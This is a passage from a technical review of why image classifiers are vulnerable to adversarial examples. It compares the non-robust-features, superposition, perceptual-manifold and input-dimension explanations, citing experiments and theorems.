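| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
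| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The same training procedure therefore produced networks with very different resistance to attack when applied to two versions of the data. Ilyas and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability belongs partly to the data set. But the network trained on the filtered data was still far easier to fool than the network used to filter it. The filtering network had been adversarially trained, so the experiment does not remove the need for adversarial training.

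The filtered network's robustness also depends on the attack. Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 PGD steps, and accuracy at the 0.25 limit levelled off at about 48%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports only limited robustness under AutoAttack, a more reliable test, with an L∞ limit. When other learning methods were used to train networks on the filtered images, hardly any robustness remained. The filtering evidently reduces one kind of vulnerability, but not every method learns a robust classifier from the filtered images.

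### Perturbations that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected that some perturbations contain no useful features. He trained one target network and ten others on CIFAR-10. At each step of the attack, he moved the image in a direction that pushed the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten correct. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

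He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on his perturbed images matched the true labels of ordinary test images only 2.5% of the time and the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. It had learned from the visible objects rather than the perturbations. Attackers can therefore fool a network with perturbations that contain nothing another network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

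Nakkiran also produced a fragile network from data that, in his view, contain no fragile features. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Overfitting is the cause here, as it was for the SVM that Tanay and Griffin made fragile with noise images.

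In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can also be bugs. They had meant only that useful, non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing every bug would not remove it. Nakkiran's experiments do not contradict this claim, which is weaker than the one in their original abstract, where they wrote that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to non-robust features. They added that a new network learns nothing from perturbations that fool only one network, as one would expect if shared features explain transfer.

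They also pointed to the network whose predictions matched the perturbations more often than the visible objects, 43.7% to 16.2%. But in Nakkiran's own run with ordinary PGD and an L∞ limit, the new network matched the true labels only 23.7% of the time and the shifted labels 40.4%. That 23.7% is still well above chance, and on these data a network that had learned only from the visible objects would match the true labels close to 0% of the time. The network therefore learned something from the perturbations, though less than it learned from the objects.

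Goh (2019) raised a separate objection to the random-target version in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showing that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the labels are random. The feature starts out uncorrelated with the labels, but an attack towards "cat" raises it slightly and an attack towards "dog" lowers it slightly. A new network can learn from the faint correlation this creates. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version to prevent this. In that version, the robust features still point to the original class, so a network that relied on them would give the wrong answer on the test.

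### A definition that is too broad

Nakkiran called the formal definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous" because every data set has such features. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all ordinary images. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, made a related point by adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one. The sum predicts the label because of the robust feature, and an attacker can reverse the prediction by changing the fragile one.

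Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary fits the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Its score is u cos θ + z sin θ, where u separates the classes and z hardly varies in the data. The score is useful because of u and easy to reverse because of z, even though z predicts nothing. The definition therefore cannot distinguish the theory that perturbations exploit real patterns from the theory that they exploit a tilted boundary.

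The relabelling experiment tests whether the perturbations changed only useless directions such as z. If they had, a new network trained with the fixed rule could have learned nothing from them that helps on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose, but argue that the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses. They also cite it against Tanay and Griffin's overfitting explanation, because the perturbations contain information about the target class that holds for new images.

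A tilted boundary is not necessarily a sign of overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, for which the most accurate classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, each weight is the class average divided by the variance in that direction. If one direction has average 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has average 0.03 and standard deviation 0.01, the weights are 1 and 300. The resulting boundary is tilted by about 88 degrees from the nearest-centroid boundary, but it is the most accurate one possible and classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly. A change of about 0.03 moves a typical input across it. A classifier that used only the first direction would be much harder to fool, but its accuracy would be 84%.

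### Usefulness under other learning methods

Li and colleagues questioned whether patterns that look like noise to people should count as useful. They took images filtered by an ordinary network and trained new networks on them using three label-free methods. One learns to match two altered versions of the same picture, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

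This ratio was at least 0.79 under every method, including ordinary supervised training, for CIFAR-10 images filtered by a robust network. It fell as low as 0.31 for images filtered by an ordinary network. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning and capture little of what an image shows.

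This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but leaves intact its core, which is that the patterns help to predict labels. Training without labels does little to favour a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The dispute is partly about the word "useful", but it also affects how widely the explanation applies, since a network trained without labels may be vulnerable for reasons that the relabelling experiment did not test.

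*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports fragile but predictive features in medical images. These features generally look like noise to people, whereas robust features correspond more closely to anatomy. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary, unperturbed test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these images. That is compatible with the definition, because a feature can predict the label on average and still indicate the wrong label on particular images. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features because each one an attacker reverses adds to the loss. It links this to less overlap between features inside the network.

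### Is the model or the data at fault?

In the weak-features model, the linear explanation and the non-robust features explanation are both correct. The algebra of linear classifiers shows how 10,000 shifts of 0.06 add up, but it doesn't explain why the classifier has those weights. Tsipras and colleagues explain that training spreads weight over thousands of weak features because each one carries a little information about the label, and their errors cancel when the classifier averages them.

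The data-based account also needs something like this addition, because the fact that a pattern predicts the label doesn't determine how small a change will reverse it. In the weak-features model, the change can be small because the classifier sums many tiny contributions. In a deep network, a pattern could also be fragile because the network responds to it in a steep, nonlinear way, and the relabelling experiment would give the same result.

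The two explanations disagree about whether more nonlinear networks would resist attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped they would, but in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the limit on accuracy under attack holds for every classifier, however nonlinear. The filtered data set also counts against a purely model-based explanation, since ordinary training produced networks with 4.5% and 48.2% accuracy under the same attack when only the training images differed. However, nobody measured how linear those two networks were around the test images, so the filtered data may also have changed their linearity.

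The data are not always the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one because using every predictive feature lowers the training loss. They conclude that vulnerability is a "human phenomenon" because people want classifiers to ignore changes that people cannot see, but ordinary training does not include that requirement.

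## The case that the internal representation of concepts is the cause

Patterns in the data can explain which directions help a classifier predict the label, but a network also has to represent those patterns internally. Two recent accounts attribute adversarial examples to flaws in this representation. One is that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, and the features interfere with each other. The other is that the set of images a network assigns to a concept spreads through almost all of image space.

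### Five features in two dimensions

The outputs of a layer with m units are a list of m numbers, or a point in an m-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature, such as the presence of a dog's snout, corresponds to a direction in this space. If feature i has strength xᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length 1, the layer's output is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

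The next layer can read off feature t by taking the dot product of h and wₜ. This works perfectly if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but an m-dimensional space can contain only m such directions. A network that represents more than m features must use some directions that overlap, which is called superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

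In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the reading for its neighbour, feature 1, is 0.31 instead of zero. The toy network can correct this by adding a bias of −0.31 to each reading and applying a ReLU, which also turns negative readings into zero. The bias also lowers the reading for a feature that is present with strength 1 to 0.69. The correction fails when both neighbours of an absent feature are present, but if each neighbour is independently present in 10% of inputs, both are present in only 1%.

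An attacker can create such combinations deliberately. Raising features 2 and 5 by ε and lowering features 3 and 4 by ε moves the reading for feature 1, before the bias and the ReLU, by

ε(0.31 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.31) = 2.24ε

although feature 1 itself has not changed. In general, the reading moves by ε times the sum of the absolute overlaps |wₜ·wᵢ| over all the other features. This is the formula ε‖w‖₁ for the best L∞ attack on a linear classifier, with overlaps in place of pixel weights.

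The sum can be large when there are many features. If 100 features had random directions in 20 dimensions, the average overlap would be about 0.18 in absolute value, and nudges to the other 99 with signs chosen to add up would move the reading by about 18ε. Nudges with random signs would typically move it by only 2.2ε. A network can therefore tolerate the interference on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to an attacker. In a real network, though, the attacker controls only the pixels, so they have to find a small change to the image that nudges many internal features at once.

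### The same sum, with an explanation of the weights

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a network in which superposition and the linear explanation can be compared directly. The network's inputs fall into k groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. One linear layer compresses the inputs to m numbers, and a second computes the k class scores from them. If m is smaller than k, the classes must share dimensions.

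With no nonlinear step between the layers, the whole network is a linear classifier. The best L2 perturbation from class s towards class t has the direction

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where W is the matrix of first-layer weights and wₜ and wₛ are the second layer's weights for the two classes. This is once again the target's template minus the current class's template. The perturbations that PGD found were almost parallel to it, with a cosine between 0.92 and 0.97.

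Superposition explains what those templates contain. An input that is evidence for a third class should not affect the choice between s and t, but it gets a non-zero weight because the third class's direction overlaps with theirs. When Stevinson and colleagues made m equal to k, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which group had the largest total.

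The linear explanation does not predict this result. The wider network is just as linear as the narrow one and has the same number of inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples in this sense. Stevinson and colleagues say their account "refines" the linear explanation. They argue that linearity makes gradient-based attacks possible and superposition determines which directions are sensitive. The algebra seems to support this. But if the same linear design is fragile with few internal dimensions and robust with enough of them, linearity cannot be the primary cause of the difference.

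The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack formula does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula holds for any network of this form, whether or not its features overlap. It also notes that the successful control changed the layer's width rather than removing the overlap at a fixed width. Stevinson and colleagues did run the converse test, keeping m fixed and adding classes, and accuracy under attack fell steadily.

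### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in a short passage of their 2022 paper. They observed that without superposition, a toy network computes its first feature from the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and with superposition the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). An attacker can change many inputs slightly so that the effects of the small extra weights add up. More training data would not remove these weights, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Tanay and Griffin, by contrast, attribute adversarial examples to overfitting.

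They tested the idea with perturbations whose L2 norm was at most a tenth of the average input's. Gradient descent had trouble finding attacks on very sparse inputs because most ReLUs were at zero and passed no gradient back. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

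A simple calculation gives a reason for this match. If n features of equal length are spread evenly over m dimensions, the best perturbation of a given L2 length moves its target √(n/m) times as far as it would without superposition. For the pentagon, this factor is √2.5, or about 1.6. The toy network's loss is a squared error, so the damage to the target feature should grow roughly in proportion to n/m, the number of features per dimension.

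Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much of the problem superposition causes in practice. Gorton and Lewis were bolder, and suggested in August 2025 that it might be the primary cause. They used toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and tested causation in two directions:

- **From superposition to vulnerability.** They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were easier to fool. With attacks calculated as in the 2022 work, the correlation was about 0.99.
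- **From robustness to superposition.** They trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were harder to fool and represented fewer features per dimension.

The first test has a weakness, because changing the sparsity of the features also changes the inputs the networks are tested on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is, since sparser inputs switch on fewer ReLUs. The second test avoids the problem by comparing networks at the same sparsity.

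Two of their results suggest that the number of features per dimension does not fully explain a network's vulnerability. With gradient-based attacks, vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed opposite pairs. The adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

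### Measuring superposition in image networks

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's outputs by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and others trained adversarially with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of dictionary entries in use, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that those networks have less superposition.

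This experiment changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. The researchers had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether it became harder to fool, so whether superposition causes vulnerability in real networks remains untested. They could think of no other reason for the reconstruction error to fall, but Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested for confounding factors. For example, a robust network's outputs might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. Adversarial training might also remove non-robust features, which would reduce superposition as a by-product.

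Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries an image activates. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 after the fast gradient sign method and 351 after PGD. The rise under PGD fits the view that attacks work by activating many interfering features. But the fast gradient sign method hardly changed the count in that stage, and an attacked image may also activate many entries simply because it is unlike the images the sparse autoencoder was trained on.

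A different measurement gave a conflicting result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

A hundred entries with equal shares give an F of 100 features, and unequal shares give a lower F. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the degree of superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this ratio. Bereska and colleagues found that it did when the task was hard or the network small, but that the ratio could rise as the network became more robust when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity. They found both patterns across several architectures, on MNIST, a similar set of clothing images and CIFAR-10, and concluded that the simple form of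 the hypothesis is wrong.

Their result is evidence against the idea that robust networks are robust because they represent fewer features. Interference could still be a mechanism, since a network could represent more features but arrange them so that an attacker gains less. Both measurements depend on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers the features the network uses.

Stevinson and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders by studying only the last layer, where the weights give each class's direction. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They asked whether the overlaps between class directions predict how an attack that changes the predicted class from one to another affects the scores of all the other classes. For example, when an attack made a network classify a truck as a car, it also lowered the horse score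 and raised the ship score.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with m = 2, but only 0.16 with m = 10, where there are as many dimensions as classes. The theory predicts this decline, because with little overlap there is little effect on other classes to explain. The network with m = 2 classified 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with m = 10. However, Shi and colleagues note that the networks' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer became narrower. Reducing the overlap in the last layer therefore did not make these networks noticeably harder to fool, so most of their vulnerability must come from elsewhere, possibly from superposition in earlier layers.

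Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The toy models support that claim. How much superposition contributes in an ordinary image network is still unknown.

### The set of images that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. They sample it by changing random noise images until the network's confidence in the class exceeds 90%.

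They estimate the set's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their D main directions:

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

One estimate is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and D if they vary equally in all D directions. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d). The second-nearest neighbour is therefore more than 10% farther away than the nearest about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions and practically never in 500. By this measure, CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have about 20 dimensions, and an ordinary network's perceptual manifold has at least 500.

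The dimension matters because a set that extends in more directions tends to come closer to any given point. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with ellipsoids placed at random in image space. Each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. This is the mean squared difference between two random pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072.

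These ellipsoids are very large, with radii between 6 and 30 in a space whose opposite corners are 55 apart. An attacker still cannot reach the full-dimensional ones, because a perturbation that changes every pixel by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3. The toy calculation supports the direction of the effect, but it does not explain why real perturbations can be so small.

### Dimension and robustness across 18 networks

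The link between low participation ratios and resistance to attack, which the theory predicts, comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Four of them show the range:

| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Samples from the perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Look like noise |
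| 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable for these three classes |

Starting images were also further from lower-dimensional manifolds. The squared distance between a random noise image and the sample reached from it was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks in much the same order. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same pattern.

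The linear explanation makes no such prediction. All 18 networks take inputs with the same number of pixels, so the number of pixels cannot explain why some resist attacks better than others. This is one of Salvatore and colleagues' main arguments against theories based on high dimension in general. In their view, the dimension that matters is that of the perceptual manifold, which differs between networks and which training can reduce. They also find the linear explanation insufficient because attacks with many steps succeed more than attacks with fewer steps, and because Tanay and Griffin argue that linear classifiers need not be fragile.

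They also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They required a similarity score of at least 0.6, about twice the usual score for an ordinary photograph and a short description. For images with 150,528 values, the participation ratio was above 135,000, both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters. The high dimension therefore cannot come from what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

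### How much the dimension explains

"Dimension" is a misleading name for what the two estimates measure, which is how the samples are spread out. In the strict sense, every perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust networks, because a network's probabilities are continuous. Any image that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small region of images that also qualify. Samples that start as noise can keep much of its spread. A million images of unmodified random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's.

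For the same reason, the distances are not independent evidence, since the sampling procedure itself links short distances with high ratios.

Some of the correlation with robustness may reflect differences in confidence. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, so the 90% confidence threshold is harder for them to meet than for ordinary networks. Dividing all of a network's scores by the same number greater than 1 would shrink its perceptual manifolds without changing its decisions or its accuracy under attack.

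The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent what people recognise as a cat, but people would still recognise the cat if faint noise were added in any direction. The set of images people call cats is therefore much larger than the set of cat photographs, and strictly speaking it also has full dimension.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust unless the dimension of their perceptual manifolds comes down to that of human concepts. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for images with a black or white right half is a counterexample to the general claim. If its scores are converted into probabilities, the gradient always points along the classifier's weight vector. Samples that start from noise therefore keep almost all of the noise's variation in the other 9,999 directions, unless many pixels reach their limits. The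 participation ratio would be in the thousands, yet an attacker has to change half the image by half the brightness range to fool the classifier. A low ratio may still be necessary for networks that classify photographs, but the reason would have to be specific to photographs.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found what looks like the opposite relationship. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through image space and searched each slice for an image that the network would confidently assign to a given class. They defined the effective dimension of the class as the total number of dimensions minus the smallest number of slice dimensions at which the search reliably succeeded. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was above 3,000 for every class. Networks that were more accurate or coped better with corrupted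 images had class regions of higher dimension. Fort and colleagues did not measure resistance to adversarial perturbations, so the two findings can both be true. Higher-dimensional class regions can accompany greater robustness to corrupted images but less robustness to adversarial perturbations, which makes it hard to treat high dimension in itself as the cause of fragility.

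## Does high dimension by itself make small changes decisive?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the fragility of linear classifiers to the number of input dimensions, because the change an attacker can make to the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Tanay and Griffin objected that the original score is a sum over the same n pixels, so it also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows. The attacker's change then stays the same fraction of the original score.

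### How the margin grows with n

If a two-class linear classifier has no bias and its weights are all 1 or −1, changing each of an input's n entries by ε in the direction of its weight moves the score by εn. To change the predicted class, ε must therefore be at least the margin divided by n. When the entries have a size of about 1, the effect of dimension then depends on how fast the margin grows with n.

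If the weights are unrelated to the input, about half the products wᵢxᵢ are positive and half negative. They mostly cancel, so the score is typically about √n in size, and the change needed per dimension is √n/n = 1/√n. If every dimension instead adds a fixed amount c to the margin, the margin is cn and the change needed per dimension is c, however many dimensions there are. Karpathy's ten-entry example, scaled up to 12,288 entries, needs an even smaller change than 1/√n because the score stays at −3 while n grows.

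| Margin | Change needed at n = 100 | Change needed at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| √n | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 × n | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A classifier whose weights are unrelated to the input is useless, because the sign of its score is random. But an accurate classifier can also have a margin of order √n. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the 10,000 weak features add up to an average margin of 3√n, so changing each feature by 3/√n, or 0.03, cancels that margin.

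In that model, removing features would not make the classifier harder to fool. With 100 features instead of 10,000, a shift of 0.03 per feature would still cancel the average margin, but the classifier would be right only 62% of the time. The extra features make it possible to classify accurately when each feature is only weakly informative.

Fragility also doesn't require many dimensions. In their 2018 paper, Tanay and Griffin show that a boundary can tilt until it almost touches the data even when the images have only two adjustable values. In two dimensions, however, random noise would often cross such a boundary too, so the example lacks the contrast between adversarial perturbations and random noise.

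### Digits enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200

Tanay and Griffin tested the argument from dimension on handwritten 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplies n by 51, and added a little random noise to every pixel at both sizes. A linear SVM made 2.7% errors at either size, and its weights looked much the same. They then increased the perturbation until 99% of the test digits were misclassified:

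| Image size | L2 size of the perturbation | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 200 × 200 | 31 | 0.16 |

The typical change is the L2 size divided by √n. If the typical change had shrunk as 1/√n, it would have fallen to 0.023 in the larger images, and an L2 size of 4.6 would have been enough for both image sizes. The result is consistent with a margin that grows in proportion to n.

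Enlarging an image adds pixels but almost no information, because the new pixels can be predicted from their neighbours. In the simplest case, each pixel becomes a block of identical copies. Dividing each weight of a linear classifier equally among the copies adapts it to the larger images. This leaves every score and the sum of the absolute weights unchanged, so an L∞ attacker needs the same ε. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that more pixels always make a classifier easier to fool. It does not test what happens when the new pixels add independent evidence, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

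### Why networks can still get worse on enlarged images

Deep networks gave the opposite result in a similar test. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 × 32 to as much as 256 × 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks of nearly identical design at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on the size. With larger images, however, the networks became easier to fool, and the L1 norm of the loss gradient, which predicts how much the loss rises per unit of ε, grew in proportion to √n.

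Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace this growth to the way engineers choose a network's random starting weights. If a unit has n inputs, its weights usually start with a variance proportional to 1/n, so that its output has a similar size whatever n is. A typical weight is then about 1/√n, and the absolute weights add up to about √n. An L∞ attacker can therefore change the score by about ε√n, while the size of the score itself does not depend on n, so the ε needed is again proportional to 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the gradient grows in this way for a broad class of ReLU networks with random weights, almost regardless of their architecture. They also point out that Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to n because they overlooked how weights shrink as n rises.

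The theorem applies only before training. The experiments show that ordinary training doesn't remove the growth, but adversarial training with PGD does. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the training perturbations larger, the gradient grew more slowly with n and eventually stopped growing. Accuracy barely fell at first, but it began to fall more around the point where the growth stopped. With strong enough adversarial training, the networks achieved about the same combinations of accuracy and robustness at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32.

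Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, found the same pattern with enlarged digits. Ordinarily trained networks were much easier to fool on larger copies. For adversarially trained networks, the L2 size of the perturbation needed to fool them doubled each time the side of the image doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, so the change per pixel stayed the same.

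Shafahi and colleagues also proved that the best achievable robustness scales in this way. If a classifier resists L2 perturbations of size ε on the original digits, we can replace each pixel with a b × b block of copies and build a new classifier that averages each block before applying the old one. Averaging shrinks any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so the new classifier resists perturbations of size bε. The images' L2 norms also grow by a factor of b, so the larger digits are no harder to classify robustly than the originals. They conclude that the extra fragility of ordinarily trained networks comes from "the weakness of the training process".

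Random starting weights probably explain much of the difference between these networks and the SVM. A CIFAR-10 photograph enlarged to 256 × 256 has 196,608 values, but only 3,072 of them can vary independently. The training images never vary in the other 98% of directions, because copies of the same pixel would have to differ. Melamed and colleagues showed that, in a simpler kind of network, gradient descent leaves the starting weights in such directions unchanged. In an SVM, regularisation removes these weights because they don't help fit the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, a network's gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap widened as √n. They suggest that, away from the training data, networks drift back towards their initial behaviour.

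### Real photographs at higher resolution

Copied pixels are an artificial test, because a higher-resolution photograph contains detail that a smaller one lacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large pictures and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 16 networks for each data set and size, some with defences, and measured the smallest perturbation with which an iterative gradient attack could fool each network on 90% of the pictures it normally gets right. For the most robust network at each size, the typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 was:

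| Pictures | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kinds of food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.4 times |
| 15 kinds of vegetable seed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 3.9 times |
| AI-generated pictures, classed by generator | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 4.7 times |

Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies n by 39. A margin that grew as √n would make the necessary change 6.25 times smaller, and a margin that grew in proportion to n would leave it unchanged. The results for all three data sets fall between these two cases. The effect is largest for the AI-generated pictures, where the network has to identify which program made the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues.

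That would fit the view that networks rely on faint but predictive patterns, since higher-resolution images contain more of them. The networks were also generally more accurate on the larger pictures, so accuracy changed along with pixel count. A larger first layer cannot be the whole reason, because one of the designs uses CLIP, which always receives images resized to 224 × 224. Without any defence, the typical change needed to fool it on the food pictures still fell by a factor of about 2.5.

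Higher resolution can also help a defender. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, at 256 × 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Networks trained in the ordinary way were again easier to fool at higher resolution. But adversarial training achieved much better combinations of accuracy and robustness at 256 × 256 than at the smaller sizes.

### Concentration of measure

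Another argument from dimension does not assume that classifiers are linear. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional distributions, almost every point is close to any set whose probability is not extremely small. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a set that has 1% of the probability and lies a short distance from 99% of the points. If a classifier's errors make up that set, almost every correctly classified input has an error nearby.

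Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, worked this out for points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. Goodfellow was one of the authors. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if it classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of order

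Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p.

The proof uses the arrangement that keeps a classifier's errors as far as possible from all other points, which is a single round cap around a pole. On an ordinary sphere with radius 1, a cap that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so the top 1% starts at a height of only 0.10. Almost all the other points are near the equator, so the average distance to the cap is also about 0.10.

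A flat boundary cuts off such a cap, so for a given error rate on the sphere, it keeps the errors as far away as possible, and any curved boundary brings them closer. This counts against the view that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples, although a nonlinear classifier can still be harder to fool if it makes fewer errors.

The theorem also applies only if the classifier makes some errors. In 500 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Errors were therefore rare but close to almost every point. A network with quadratic units had adversarial examples when trained on a million points, but with an unlimited supply of points it learned an exactly correct boundary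 and had none, so high dimension alone did not create the errors.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It covers any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, where U = 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the whole space. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give after correcting a misprint, a random image from the class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of another predicted class with probability at least

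1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

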